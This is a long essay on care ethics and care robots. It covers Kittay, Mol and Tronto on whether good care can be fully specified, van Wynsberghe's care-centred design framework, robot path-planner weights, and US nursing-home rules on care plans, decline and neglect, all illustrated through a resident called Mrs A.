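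Eva Feder Kittay's *Love's Labor* (1999) starts from dependency and draws on her life with her daughter, who had severe cognitive disabilities. Kittay objects that theories of justice often picture society as an agreement between independent equals, which leaves out people who depend on others and the people who look after them. Everyone is dependent for part of their life. A carer who puts a dependent person first becomes less able to provide for herself, so she needs support too. Kittay calls the duty to provide it *doulia*, after the doula, who looks after a new mother so that the mother can look after her baby. Lifting Mrs A in a way that injures the carer's back is therefore bad care, even if Mrs A is comfortable.

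In *The Logic of Care*, the Dutch philosopher Annemarie Mol (2008) draws on her observations of diabetes care in a hospital to contrast two ways of organising treatment. In a logic of choice, professionals supply the facts, the patient weighs them and decides, and the professionals carry out the decision. In a logic of care, patients, professionals and devices keep adjusting treatment to the patient's body and life.

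Her clearest case comes from a discussion she chaired between ethicists and psychiatrists about a man on a psychiatric ward who does not want to get up. Most of the ethicists would have let him stay in bed because he was harming nobody, though one wondered whether he was well enough to choose. A retired professor of psychotherapy said that, with enough staff, he would send a nurse to sit by the bed and ask why, since perhaps the man's wife was not coming that afternoon. In the professor's view, offering him the choice of staying in bed neglects him as much as forcing him out of it.

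### The argument against full specification

Tronto's and Mol's work together supports an argument that nobody could write a complete specification of good care:

1. What people need from care is particular to each of them.
2. Their needs change during care, partly because of the care.
3. Only their response shows whether the care has met their needs.
4. So nobody can state in advance everything that good care of a person will involve.

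Care needs differ from person to person. Tronto (2010), in *Creating Caring Institutions*, describes a frail woman with osteoporosis who refuses to move into assisted living because the places near her do not take dogs. A no-dogs rule that suits most residents would take away much of what makes her life good. This is a reason not to write one specification of good care for everybody, but someone who knew her could still write one for her that includes her dog. A care plan is a partial attempt at that.

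Mol gives detailed evidence from diabetes treatment that people's needs change during care. Before portable blood-sugar monitors, many patients had their level measured every few months, before breakfast, and everyone was pleased if it was below 10 millimoles per litre. Portable monitors and fast-acting insulin then allowed many patients to stay below 10 all day, which became the new target. Tighter control led to more episodes of dangerously low blood sugar, so patients began using the monitors to catch those as well. The monitors had changed the goal they were meant to serve. Mol writes that even now a limit of 10 does not suit people who are newly diagnosed or going through a bad time. In her summary, doctor and patient have to "try, adjust, try again" during treatment to find the right target.

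Rules with conditions, such as "if the skin reddens, turn her more often", work for changes that someone has foreseen and can detect, but they do not help when the measure of success itself changes, as it did with the monitors.

The claim about the person's response is the weakest. Tronto writes that care-receiving "provides the only way to know that caring needs have actually been met". She uses "response" broadly, so a piano that sounds right after tuning counts as responding. But if any effect on the person is a response, a skin check or a blood test would be enough to detect it, and those are easy to specify. If a response is only what the person shows or says, the claim is false, because Mrs A can be contented while unwashed.

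### Turning a person in bed

Turning people to prevent pressure sores looks like a counterexample to the argument. The International Guideline's *Repositioning for Pressure Injury Prevention* (2025) explains that these sores, also called pressure ulcers or injuries, by definition cannot form without a mechanical load on the tissue. Everyone who cannot move therefore needs relief from that load, whatever their preferences, and this need does not change from day to day. The person's reaction is a poor guide because damage can start deep in the body and stay invisible for hours or even weeks. The instruction "Turn her every two hours, day and night" looks like a complete specification, and nursing homes have used it for decades.

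Sharp, Schulz Moore and McLaws (2019), in *Two-Hourly Repositioning for Prevention of Pressure Ulcers in the Elderly*, examined how the two-hourly turning rule had worked in eight Australian care homes, using records from the last week of life of 80 residents. Staff had judged 73 to be at risk of pressure sores, and the notes recorded two-hourly turning for 70 of them. Twenty-five of the 73 died with at least one sore. Some had arrived with sores from hospital or home, but of the 67 at-risk residents for whom the timing was known, 14 had developed a new one in the care home.

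The notes also listed "behaviours of concern" for 58 of the 80 residents, such as "screams when woken to be repositioned" and "pushing staff hands away". Doctors had authorised restraint for 22 of the 58. Sharp and colleagues suspect that much of this behaviour came from pain and months of broken sleep.

The records in their study show that the rule for turning residents took no account of sleep or pain, and that staff recorded residents' protests as symptoms when they might have been evidence about the care. The study does not show that turning is useless. It had no comparison group, the residents were dying, and a note that someone turned a resident is weak proof that it happened, so nobody can tell from these records how many sores the turning prevented.

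The two-hour interval for turning people was never firmly established. *Patient Repositioning during Hospitalization and Prevention of Pressure Ulcers* (2024) traces it to an observational study of 100 people, in which older adults turned every two to three hours had fewer sores than those turned less often. *TEAM-UP for quality* (2018) set out a trial that would randomly assign nine nursing homes to intervals of two, three or four hours, because newer foam mattresses might make longer intervals safe. The expert panel behind *Recommendation 2.0 Evidence Profile*, from the Registered Nurses' Association of Ontario (RNAO), suggests turning people every two to four hours. Sharp and colleagues would give every resident an air mattress that shifts the pressure every few minutes without waking anyone.

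So people can specify an important part of good care in advance, namely a limit on how long anyone lies on the same spot. For that need, Tronto's "only way" is wrong. But the limit doesn't settle when to turn this woman tonight, whether to wake her for it, or whether a mattress could make turning her unnecessary. Her response matters for those decisions because it shows how the rule burdens her. The argument therefore rules out a complete specification of good care, but not a partial one that sets limits and tells the carer what to watch for and when to reconsider.

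Tronto would probably accept that, since she wants institutions to be more explicit about their purposes than families are. She objects to institutions that treat needs as fixed, because she expects them to misjudge those needs and do harm in trying to meet them. She wants residents and staff to have a permanent forum where they can dispute what is needed, and home-care workers to have paid time to meet and compare notes.

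### Objections and replies

One of the two dangers Tronto names in care is *paternalism*, in which carers assume they know better than the person what the person needs. Her safeguards are responsiveness and a real say for residents. She observes that in institutions run by experts, staff are likely to take a resident's suggestions as resistance or obstruction, and the Australian notes fit that description well. Mol's account is more open to the charge of paternalism. A nurse who sits by the bed and asks the man why he doesn't want to get up may learn something important, but he may answer and still refuse. Mol grants that choice is usually much better than force, but the story gives no rule for what the nurse should do next, so care ethics needs a separate account of refusal.

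The other danger is *parochialism*, or favouring the people one is close to. This is a serious problem for Noddings, who models care as a relationship between two people. In a care home, a resident who smiles and shares the carer's language may get a less hurried wash than other residents. Tronto replies that who cares for whom is a political question, which the institution should decide openly, considering everyone's needs. This is a good reply, but it depends on an idea of equal treatment that does not follow from attentiveness alone.

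Critics also find care ethics vague. Edwards (2009) examined three versions, including Gilligan's and Tronto's, and concluded that the theory is least plausible where it is most distinctive. He argues that its more plausible forms are neither distinct enough from the four standard principles of medical ethics (respect for autonomy, doing good, avoiding harm and justice) nor better than them. This criticism has force against care ethics as a moral theory, since a definition of care that covers roof repairs can't settle many disputes about washing. The theory's originality matters less to someone writing goals for care. The principle of doing good already implies that somebody should treat Mrs A's sore skin, but Tronto's phases help to establish whether nobody noticed it, nobody took responsibility for it, or somebody treated it badly.

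Pirni and colleagues respond to the vagueness by adding two principles, autonomy and vulnerability. They accept Tronto's worry that general principles are too broad to justify particular acts, so they intend theirs to guide decisions without dictating them. These principles give designers a starting point, but the hard cases are still those in which autonomy and vulnerability conflict.

An ethic that praises attention to other people's needs may make attentive people easier to exploit. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Care Ethics* lists this among the standard criticisms, as the "slave morality" objection. Motivational displacement looks especially risky for an underpaid care assistant whose manager knows that she will stay late rather than leave someone wet. Tronto discusses the political philosopher Diemut Bubeck's analysis of care in terms of exploitation, and counts it as a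 warning sign when care work falls to people of a particular class, race or sex. Kittay's *doulia* is the most direct answer because it makes support for the carer part of what a society owes, although it can work only if somebody pays for that support.

In her introduction to Gilligan's 2013 lectures, the philosopher Victoria Camps calls care and justice equally important, whereas Gilligan's early readers often thought she wanted care to replace justice. Care needs justice alongside it. Mrs A's right to choose when she gets up protects her when the carer is inattentive or doesn't like her. And if she and her neighbour both want to be washed at eight and only one carer is on duty, the carer cannot decide who should wait just by paying close attention to each of them.

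## What care ethics requires of robots

The qualities Tronto looks for in good care, such as attentiveness and responsibility, are qualities of people. A robot may lift Mrs A competently, but it is doubtful whether it can be attentive to her or take responsibility for what happens. Some philosophers conclude that robots should have little part in care. Others, including Aimee van Wynsberghe, ask what a robot must be like for the people around it to keep caring well.

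### Whether a robot can care

In *In the Hands of Machines?* (2006), Robert and Linda Sparrow argue that almost every task in looking after older people also serves social and emotional needs, which robots cannot meet. Even a floor-cleaning robot may deprive a resident of her chat with the cleaner. They also predict that homes short of money will use robots to reduce human contact, a worry that would remain however good the robots became. Parviainen and Pirhonen, who start from the importance of touch, conclude that robots can take care of older patients but cannot care about them.

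The Sparrows are concerned mainly with the person receiving care. Umbrello, Capasso and colleagues (2021), in *Value Sensitive Design to Achieve the UN SDGs with AI*, distinguish such work from writing about carers and standards of care, where they place Shannon Vallor. In *Carebots and Caregivers* (2011), Vallor argues that people learn empathy and reciprocity by looking after others. A daughter who hands her father's care to a machine may lose this chance to learn, even if he is well looked after. But exhaustion can also destroy empathy, so Vallor doesn't think carers should do everything themselves. A robot that gives the daughter some rest might help her go on caring.

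Mark Coeckelbergh thinks that critics hold robots to too high a standard. In *Health Care, Capabilities, and AI Assistive Technologies* (2010), he points out that if care had to involve deep feeling, much of the care that people give now would also be inadequate. This is a fair warning against comparing robots with ideal nurses. But it doesn't make robots equivalent to human nurses, because a nurse who feels nothing one day may still be moved or ashamed the next.

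Coeckelbergh would judge care partly by people's *capabilities*, meaning what they are able to do and be. In *Robot Caregivers* (2010), Jason Borenstein and Yvette Pearson use capabilities to guide the design of care robots, which should expand what people with impairments can do in their physical and social surroundings. If a robot lets Mrs A reach the garden when she likes, she has gained a capability, whether or not the robot feels anything.

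Amanda Sharkey applies the same approach to dignity. As Santoni de Sio and van Wynsberghe (2015) report in *When Should We Use Care Robots?*, she grants that a robot won't be rude because it is tired or overworked. But she expects that many people would find life impoverished if robots did most of the caring and human company disappeared. She also judges assistive, monitoring and companion robots separately, which makes sense because they pose different risks.

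In *Service Robots, Care Ethics, and Design* (2016), van Wynsberghe offers a way round the dispute. She doubts that a robot can be a moral agent, but her account doesn't require it to be one because she locates care in a practice. *Emotional Labor and the Problem of Exploitation in Roboticized Care Practices* (2024) quotes her definition of a practice as attitudes, actions and "interactions between actors (human and non-human)" that together realise the values of care. For example, a carer who draws a curtain before a bed bath protects a resident's privacy, even though the curtain doesn't care about it. On this view, a robot doesn't have to care either, as long as it takes part in a practice in which people do. The designer's job is to find out how the robot changes what those people do.

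### Care-centred value-sensitive design

In value-sensitive design, engineers treat moral and social values as requirements from the start of a project. Critics complained that it didn't specify which values to choose. Van Wynsberghe's version, *care-centred value-sensitive design*, uses Tronto's values but replaces "responsiveness" with "reciprocity" to stress that the person receiving care takes an active part.

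The framework has five components, which KIVI's *Care Centered Value Sensitive Design*, a set of slides from the Dutch engineers' institute, illustrates with examples:

1. *Context* is where the care happens, such as a hospital ward, a nursing home or the person's own home.
2. *Practice* is the activity, such as lifting, bathing, feeding or delivering things. Like the context, it changes what a value means and how much weight it has.
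3. *Actors* are the people involved. They may be a nurse and a patient, but also relatives or other staff.
4. *Type of robot* records whether the machine enhances what a carer can do, assists her or replaces her.
5. *Manifestation of the moral elements* is how attentiveness, responsibility, competence and reciprocity show themselves in this particular practice.

To use the framework, a team first describes the practice without the robot and identifies its values, roles and responsibilities. The team then describes the robot, analyses the practice again with the robot in it, compares the two versions and makes recommendations. Van Wynsberghe intends the framework for both existing and new robots, but once a robot is finished, only small changes may be possible. The framework is a starting point for judgement and contains no formula for weighing one value against another.

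Her best-known example, in *Designing Robots for Care* (2013), compares two ways of lifting a patient. In one, an autonomous robot picks up and moves the person. In the other, a carer operates a machine, such as a powered suit that adds to her strength. Both can protect the carer's back, and good versions of each might be equally safe.

The powered suit and the autonomous robot differ in what the carer still does. During a lift, a carer can also meet the patient's eyes, earn their trust and notice a new weakness on one side. A carer wearing the powered suit can still do all this, and she can slow down if Mrs A stiffens. She also remains responsible for the lift. With the autonomous robot, the carer may be in another room, so the robot has to detect the stiffening, and Mrs A may have nobody to react to. It is also less clear who is responsible for a bad hold. Van Wynsberghe therefore finds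 the carer-operated suit easier to reconcile with good care.

The comparison assumes that the carer uses the opportunity, but someone steering a slow, awkward lifting frame may watch the frame more than the person in it. Lifting with the frame should also be compared with current practice, which in a busy home may mean two hurried carers talking to each other over Mrs A's head.

### Is the activity only a means?

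Santoni de Sio and van Wynsberghe propose a test for deciding which tasks to give to robots. An activity is *goal-directed* if its main point is an outcome outside the activity. Surgery, for example, is done so that the patient recovers. An activity is *practice-oriented* if its point lies largely in doing it, as with playing a sport or spending an evening with friends. Most care is both, so the test also depends on whether the two parts can be separated. If they can, a robot may do the goal-directed part, as long as the carer keeps her role in the rest.

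Their model case is collecting urine samples from children having chemotherapy. The samples can contain toxic drug residues, and nurses often have no time to put on protective clothing. In the proposed design, a robot travels to the child's room and enters the bathroom only after a nurse confirms she is there. It takes the sample from the toilet and returns to the nurse, who decides whether to send it to the laboratory or have the robot analyse it. The nurse avoids the toxins, still sees the child and remains responsible for passing on the result.

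Delivering linen in a nursing home is an even easier case, because the purpose is to get clean sheets to residents. The Sparrows' example of the cleaner is still a reason for caution, since the person with the trolley may be the only one who says good morning to Mrs A without having come to wash or weigh her. A robot could take the sheets to the cupboard on her corridor, and a person could bring them into her room.

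Lifting is harder to divide this way, because the carer moves and reassures the patient at the same time. Santoni de Sio and van Wynsberghe think a person may legitimately see lifting as transport and prefer a machine, or see it as care and want a human to do it, so they would leave the choice to the person being lifted. They acknowledge that a nursing home can't meet every preference, and that no robot should lower a resident over a balcony because she asks. They also warn that residents won't have a real choice unless homes keep enough staff to lift those who refuse the machine.

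They don't discuss feeding, but the test is useful there. Eating enough safely is an outcome, but a meal also provides company and a chance to refuse food. A man with a clear mind and paralysed arms may regain control over his meals with a robotic spoon that he operates. For Mrs A, who may forget to swallow unless someone sits with her, the same spoon could remove the company that gets her to eat. In TU/e's *The dilemmas of a care robot in the home*, the ethicist Royakkers warns that people may start to feel like objects when robots feed and lift them. He suggests that the robot sometimes ask them for help, so that they feel useful. His suggestion seems right if the robot needs the help, but otherwise rather insulting.

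Conversation is mostly practice-oriented, meaning that its value lies mainly in the activity itself. If a resident talks about her sister, the point is that somebody listens. A robot can take over the parts that only convey information, such as telling her that physiotherapy is at ten.

The test's weakness is that the result depends on how someone describes the task. A short-staffed manager can describe almost anything as a means to an outcome, including conversation (for example, as "cognitive stimulation, fifteen minutes"). Letting the resident describe the task guards against this only if she can express a view and someone asks for it.

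### Alone with Mrs A at night

The claim that a robot need only take part in a human practice is most convincing when a carer is in the room. But suppose Mrs A wakes at three in the morning, needs the toilet and starts to climb out of bed while the only carer on the floor is busy with someone else.

In one version, the robot detects the movement, calls the carer and talks to Mrs A until the carer arrives, so it is clearly taking part in human care. In another, it helps Mrs A up, walks her to the toilet and puts her back to bed. The carer reads about it in a log at seven, too late to respond if Mrs A was frightened.

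Van Wynsberghe holds that a care practice must respond to a need rather than a want, and must meet that need through reciprocal interaction between the giver and the receiver of care. The second version responds to a need but lacks the reciprocal interaction, unless the robot itself counts as the giver, which she hoped to avoid claiming. Stretching the practice to include the manager who bought the robot and the carer who reads the log would make nearly any machine left in a room with a resident part of care.

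The reply therefore works only if somebody knows that the robot is with Mrs A, learns how she is responding in time to act, and can reach her. A designer could borrow from the urine-sample robot and have the night robot ask the carer to accept each task before it starts, except in an emergency, and to check on Mrs A afterwards. This would take some of the staff time that the home bought the robot to save.

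Mrs A's night may be worse without the robot, however. She might fall, or lie wet until the next round. In *Designing robots with care*, van Wynsberghe lists arguments for robots, including that people need care around the clock, that no single human can provide it, and that some carers abuse their patients. A robot that helps Mrs A to the toilet without a carer present may be the best option available that night. The home should still treat the robot as a safeguard for hours it can't staff, and not count those hours as human care.

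Pirni and colleagues would judge the night robot by two principles, autonomy and vulnerability, which they rank equally even in extreme conflict. If Mrs A wants to walk unaided, autonomy is a reason to let her, but vulnerability is a reason to support her with an arm around her waist. Pirni and colleagues expect the robot to improve by adjusting to people's approval and disapproval, an ability they call "synthetic sensitivity". At three in the morning, only Mrs A is there to approve or disapprove, and a robot that learns from her reactions alone may learn to do whatever keeps her quiet.

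### What residents and carers say

Philosophers can say which values are at stake, but not how residents and staff in a particular home understand them. In *From care practices to speculative vignettes*, Vetter, Dobrosovestnova and colleagues (2024) attribute the limited success of care robots partly to how people design them, and consider it critical to understand the needs and goals of everyone involved.

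In *Which Values Matter to Socially Assistive Robots in Elder Care Settings?*, Zhong and Schmiedel (2025) asked about a planned robot that would find nursing-home residents, remind them of therapy and walk them there. They recruited five residents, eight caregivers, five therapists, three relatives and two bystanders. In interviews, participants first said what mattered to them in each of the robot's six tasks, then chose three cards from a set of 14 values. Two focus groups followed, and in one, residents watched a real robot demonstrate possible interactions.

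The researchers identified 22 values. Participants mentioned competence most, followed by individuality (attention to a person's own needs and preferences), which wasn't among the values on the cards. Autonomy came up less often, mainly because it mattered at only one point in the journey, when a resident refuses to go. All the groups agreed that the resident should make the final decision. Everyone except the residents wanted the robot to try to persuade the resident first, and staff wanted it to report a refusal.

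People who agreed on a value often disagreed about what the robot should do. One resident was content for it to knock and come in, while another wanted it to ask permission, so "respect privacy" is too vague an instruction even for entering a room. Residents expected their conversations with the robot to stay confidential, but caregivers wanted to hear about a resident's physical or mental condition. Some residents wanted to walk back alone after therapy, but one caregiver said that safety should come first for those who can't judge the danger. The study included five residents from one home, so it can't show how common any of these views is.

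For *Human-Centered Reflections on Care Robots*, Londoño, Baumann and colleagues (2026) recruited online 298 people with healthcare experience or affiliation, 152 in the United States and 146 in Mexico and Chile. Each participant watched videos of four robots, which delivered supplies, helped patients into bed, measured vital signs and supported walking. Participants rated each robot on seven-point scales and could answer open questions about risks and ethics.

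Most ratings were favourable. On the ethical scale, the exoskeleton that helped patients walk scored about 0.3 points higher than either the bed-transfer robot or the vital-signs robot. This fits van Wynsberghe's preference for machines that people wear or steer, but the support is weak because the type of robot explained less than 2% of the variation in ethical ratings. The exoskeleton also did a different job from the transfer robot, and the patient wore it, whereas the carer wears it in her example.

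The written answers are more relevant to the philosophers' dispute. Some respondents thought that being moved by a machine could take away patients' dignity, while others thought it would spare them the embarrassment of depending on a person. One feared that trainees would no longer learn to take vital signs, which is close to Vallor's worry about carers' skills. Another pointed out that someone would have to stand and watch the transfer robot, so it might save no time. The study asked only people on the staff side of care, so it doesn't show designers what patients think, and the respondents had seen the robots only on video.

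### From values to code

An engineer who has collected these values still has to turn them into a program. Landuyt (2026) tried to use van Wynsberghe's method at a Dutch robotics company to make a wheeled robot called TIAGo move considerately along corridors in hospitals and care homes. *From Moral Will to Moral Skill*, a Delft mechanical engineering thesis, describes the attempt.

The company's engineers wanted to help patients but had no procedure for turning that wish into software. Landuyt found that van Wynsberghe's steps go from describing the robot to evaluating it and leave out the months of programming in between. Her method has no guidance on how a programmer should choose a number. Landuyt added a development phase and redrew the steps as a cycle. Van Wynsberghe already allows teams to repeat steps with a new prototype, so the development phase is the bigger change.

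In interviews, engineers and care staff also used the same words differently. One engineer said "Attentiveness is a trigger", meaning that a sensor detects a patient leaving the bed and sends an alarm. Nurses used attentiveness to mean reading a person's body. One nurse described reciprocity as care "with the coffee included", while an engineer called it nice to have but secondary.

Landuyt's remedy is a hierarchy, adapted from the philosopher Ibo van de Poel, that translates each value into a norm and each norm into a technical requirement. Responsiveness becomes the norm that people can tell from the robot's movement what it will do next, and then the requirement that its planner signal which side it will pass on. Attentiveness becomes a requirement to distinguish people from other obstacles. The requirements leave out much of the original values, since a robot can signal its route perfectly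 without noticing that someone is upset. But a nurse can examine the values, an engineer can examine the requirements, and they can debate the steps that connect them.

The planner compares 250 possible paths every twentieth of a second, looking three seconds ahead. It gives each path a cost,

*J* = *w*₁ × goal cost + *w*₂ × obstacle cost + *w*₃ × social cost,

and prefers paths with a low total. The social cost is lower when the robot keeps to the side on which it has begun to pass someone. In the code that Landuyt inherited, an earlier programmer had fixed the weight for this consistency at 11 and the weight for progress towards the goal at 2, where nobody could change them without editing the program. Landuyt concludes that the robot valued politeness 5.5 times as much as efficiency. That holds only if the two costs vary over similar ranges, but he is right that someone had made an ethical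 choice and left no record of it.

He then compared this planner with the robot's standard one. The social planner moved more smoothly, but it took a longer route in a narrow passage and often came within 45 centimetres of people. Twenty people, including care workers, managers and engineers, judged videos of both. In ordinary corridors, participants from hospitals preferred the standard planner because it held a steady course, and they found the social planner erratic. Those from elderly care preferred the social planner because they felt that a robot that stopped and waited seemed to ignore people. Nearly everyone preferred the social planner in an emergency scene.

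Landuyt therefore recommends separate settings for hospitals and care homes, in line with van Wynsberghe's emphasis on context. The thesis contradicts itself about these settings. A table gives the care-home robot a wide safety margin and the hospital robot a narrow one, but a later list reverses them. Landuyt also represents the care values and obstacle avoidance as weights in a sum, so the care values can be traded off in the same way as the penalty in Mrs A's wash.

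## Well-being, care plans and neglect

Landuyt had to turn a nurse's idea of attentiveness into numbers in a path planner. American nursing homes have to turn an even broader idea, well-being, into specific tasks that aides do at specific times. Federal rules prescribe most of the steps for doing this. The rules also cover harm caused by failing to act, which most of the robot rewards described earlier have no term for.

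### A goal that differs for each resident

Section 483.24 of the federal regulations (*Quality of life*, eCFR) sets the main positive goal. A home must give each resident the care and services she needs to "attain or maintain the highest practicable physical, mental, and psychosocial well-being". Psychosocial well-being includes her mood, relationships and sense of who she is. In Appendix PP, regulators explain "highest practicable" as the best level that a person's illnesses and normal ageing allow. They do not mention a shortage of staff as a limit.

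The goal therefore depends on the person. Mrs A may never dress herself again, so the goal for her is mostly to keep the abilities she still has. Her neighbour, recovering from a broken hip, might walk well enough to go home in six weeks, and a nursing home that only kept him comfortable in a chair would not be doing enough for him.

Consumer Voice's *Revised Nursing Facility Regulations Quality of Care* (2024) describes how the Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS) applies this standard. CMS considers whether the individual resident declined and, if so, whether her decline was medically unavoidable. A home cannot defend itself by showing that its care works for most residents. Robot researchers usually report averages, such as the patient-rolling robot's overall success rate. That average may help a home decide which machine to buy, but it doesn't show that the machine is right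 for Mrs A.

CMS's *Appendix PP State Operations Manual* (2023) gives the rule's purpose as an environment that "humanizes" residents' lives. This is a fair description of a good home, but it doesn't tell an aide what to do next. The regulations address this by requiring an assessment and a written plan.

### From assessment to care plan

Under the eCFR's *Requirements for States and Long Term Care Facilities*, a nursing home must complete a comprehensive assessment of each resident within 14 days of her admission. A registered nurse conducts or coordinates the assessment, which covers her physical functioning, continence, skin and diagnoses, as well as her mood, customary routine and interests. Staff must observe her, talk to her, and consult her caregivers from every shift. They must review the assessment at least every three months and repeat it in full at least once a year and within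 14 days of a significant change in her condition.

A team then has seven days to write the care plan. The team must include her doctor, a nurse, an aide who looks after her, someone from the kitchen and, as far as practicable, the resident. A shorter baseline plan, due within 48 hours of admission, covers the first weeks. The full plan must contain "measurable objectives and timeframes" for her medical, nursing, mental and psychosocial needs, and describe the services that will meet them. She has a right to see the plan, to ask for changes and to receive what it includes.

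Consumer Voice explains that a home breaks the rules if it fails to carry out the care plan, because CMS treats the plan as the home's own judgement of what the resident needs. Homes therefore write part of the standard that surveyors later apply to them, which gives a cautious manager a reason to promise little. The regulations limit this by tying the plan to the needs found in the resident's assessment, which the home also carries out.

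For Mrs A, the team might write: "With a warm flannel in her hand, Mrs A washes her own face and arms on five mornings out of seven, until the March review." A robot's designer could do much more with this objective than with "get Mrs A washed by nine", because it specifies who does what, how often and until when. A robot that washes her face for her fails to meet this objective, even though her face is clean.

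Psychosocial needs are harder to express as measurable objectives. "Mrs A will not be lonely" isn't measurable. A care plan could instead say "Mrs A joins two group activities a week", but she could sit at the back of the singing group twice a week and be as lonely as before. The regulations require measurable objectives for these needs too, so even a fully compliant care plan will contain proxy measures, and someone has to remember which needs they stand for.

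The review timetable also leaves gaps. A "significant change" means a major decline or improvement that will not normally resolve without intervention, affects more than one area of health, and calls for the team to review the plan. Mrs A's sore skin from sweating at night would probably not qualify. If it began a week after a quarterly review, nearly three months could pass before the next one. A nurse may change the plan sooner, but only if somebody notices the sore skin and tells the nurse, which takes the attentiveness that Tronto describes. A robot that followed the plan to the letter would leave the problem unaddressed until the next review.

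### When too much help is a breach

Section 483.24 also requires a home to ensure that a resident's abilities in the activities of daily living do not diminish, unless her clinical condition shows that the loss was unavoidable. These activities include washing, dressing, moving about, using the toilet, eating and communicating. Section 483.25 applies the same test to her joints' range of movement and to her mobility, which the home must support with "the maximum practicable independence".

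Suppose aides wash and dress Mrs A every morning because this takes ten minutes, while helping her do it herself takes twenty-five. She is clean and the aides stay on schedule. Four months later, she no longer tries to wash herself. Her dementia may be the cause, or she may have lost the habit because nobody let her do it. Even though the aides washed her every day, the home is in breach of the regulations unless it can show that her condition made the loss unavoidable.

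The test depends on what would have happened with different care, which nobody can be certain of in a progressive disease. A home's best evidence is a record of what she could do in November and what staff did to help her keep doing it. The home must still do for her what she can't manage alone, so it can't use the rule to justify withholding help. Her aide has to judge which duty applies, sometimes separately for each arm.

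In *GRACE* (2025), Liu, Ju and colleagues try to give a robot that judgement. One of their four simulated tasks is a bed bath during which the person's arm has to move. The robot can move the arm or ask the person to move it. The better choice depends on her *functional range of motion*, meaning the joint positions she can reach without help.

Researchers normally measure this range with motion-capture cameras. GRACE predicts it from two standard occupational-therapy tests, in which a therapist scores how well someone does tasks such as picking up blocks or touching the back of their head. One neural network compresses the scores into four numbers. A second network uses those numbers to predict whether the person can move their right arm into a given position, described by three shoulder angles and one elbow angle.

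The training data came from 11 people in their twenties. Each was recorded once moving freely and three times wearing resistance bands to imitate the effects of conditions such as stroke and multiple sclerosis. One recording was discarded, which left 43 "users". An occupational therapist on the team considered the imitation close to real limitations, but none of the data came from a frail or disabled person.

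GRACE predicted reach better than a model without the test scores, both for people left out of training and for a type of limitation left out of training. But Liu and colleagues found no evidence that it could distinguish between the ranges of people with the same limitation. This is a serious shortcoming for anyone who wants to use GRACE under the American standard, which concerns the individual resident.

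In the simulations, each task had a criterion for success and a score for "agency in action", which rises as the person does more through her own voluntary movement. The robot chose whichever action gave the person the most agency among those it predicted would complete the task. A cautious version treated a position as reachable only if the model's confidence was at least 95%. Liu and colleagues compared both versions with simple rules that set everyone's reach at 30 cm, or only 10 cm, from a resting position. Across 100 tasks and five unfamiliar users, GRACE consistently did better than these rules. The cautious version completed more tasks than the standard one but left people less to do.

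The test with a real robot covered handing over objects, not bathing. A robot arm handed a television remote, a prescription bottle and a water bottle to five of the original participants, who again wore resistance bands. They felt more agency with GRACE than with the 10 cm rule, and they grasped the object more often with GRACE than with the 30 cm rule. All five ranked GRACE as the most personalised. The gripper came slightly closer to their hands with GRACE than with the 30 cm rule, which was a disadvantage for safety.

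GRACE makes the person's own movement the objective and finishing the task a condition on it. This is much closer to the rule on decline than the dementia assistant, which lost only a few points for helping too much. But a designer could easily undo this by raising the 95% threshold. The robot would then ask Mrs A less often to lift an arm she can't lift, but it would more often move an arm she could have lifted herself. The first mistake is obvious because the arm stays on the bed. The second still counts as a success because the wash gets done, so the success rate doesn't reflect what she lost.

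GRACE also predicts only what a person can do. Liu and colleagues deliberately leave out preferences, and they recommend repeating the tests when someone's abilities change. Mrs A's shoulder might stiffen within a week, or she might be exhausted after a bad night and want someone else to do the work. The regulation requires care consistent with her "needs and choices", so an aide who does everything for her that morning has not broken the rule.

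### Neglect, abuse, accidents and refusals

Section 483.5 defines neglect as a failure by the home, its employees or its service providers to give a resident the goods and services she needs to avoid physical harm, pain, mental anguish or emotional distress. The definition doesn't mention intention, so a kind but exhausted aide can neglect someone. It also lists the home first. If nobody answered Mrs A's call because one aide was covering two floors, the failure may be the fault of whoever wrote the rota. "Service providers" could plausibly include a company that runs robots in the home under contract, although the rule's drafters probably didn't have that in mind.

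*Abuse* means willfully inflicting injury, unreasonable confinement, intimidation or punishment that results in physical harm, pain or mental anguish. It also includes depriving someone of goods or services necessary for well-being, which overlaps with neglect. "Willfully" means deliberately, whether or not the person intended harm. An aide who forgets to bring Mrs A water neglects her, but one who keeps water from her after four o'clock to save trips to the toilet at night may be abusing her, even if he thinks he is sparing her the trouble.

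The distinction between abuse and neglect applies more easily to the people who configure a robot than to the robot itself. Suppose Mrs A presses her call button constantly, and a manager sets the night robot to ignore every press after the third in an hour. As a result, Mrs A lies in wet sheets until morning. The manager acted deliberately, so the case looks more like abuse by deprivation than neglect. If a faulty software update had stopped the robot from responding without anyone's knowledge, the case would look more like neglect, and surveyors would want to know why nobody had checked.

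An accident can happen even when a home does everything it should. The regulations require surroundings as free of hazards as possible, and adequate supervision and equipment to prevent accidents. They define an *adverse event* as an undesirable and usually unanticipated event that causes, or risks, death or serious injury. A fall in the bathroom can be both an adverse event and a result of neglect. If staff knew that Mrs A needed an arm to hold and sent nobody with her, they could not easily defend themselves by saying that nobody expected her to fall that day.

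When a resident refuses a service, the care plan must describe what the home would otherwise have to provide but isn't providing because of her refusal. A missed wash is therefore not neglect in itself if she genuinely refused it. But "declined" is quick to write and can mean very different things. If Mrs A pushes away a cold flannel, she has refused that flannel. Recording that she refuses to be clean would overstate her refusal, and no longer offering to wash her would be worse. If she has dementia, whether her refusal settles the matter depends on the law of consent and capacity.

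The regulations require that a resident "is offered sufficient fluid intake" to stay hydrated and healthy. The word "offered" protects her from being forced to drink, but it also means a home can claim that a full glass left on the bedside table was an offer. Such an offer means little to a resident who no longer connects the glass with her thirst. A robot that comes at ten, twelve and two and announces "Time for some water!" has the same weakness unless it also checks whether she drank.

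### Thirst, pain and loneliness

Suppose that by two in the afternoon aides have completed and ticked off every item on Mrs A's list. They have washed and dressed her, given her her tablets, served breakfast and lunch, and wheeled her to the lounge. But she has drunk only half a cup of tea since waking, because she can't manage the new beaker. Her hip hurts, and she has learned to sit still to ease the pain. Nobody has spoken to her all day except to give her instructions.

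The list missed these things because it consists of actions, whereas neglect concerns needs. An empty box shows that an aide forgot a listed task, but nothing on the list shows that everyone overlooked a need nobody had listed. Such a need is even harder to notice when the resident is calm, because someone sitting quietly with a painful hip looks much like someone who is comfortable, both on paper and from the doorway.

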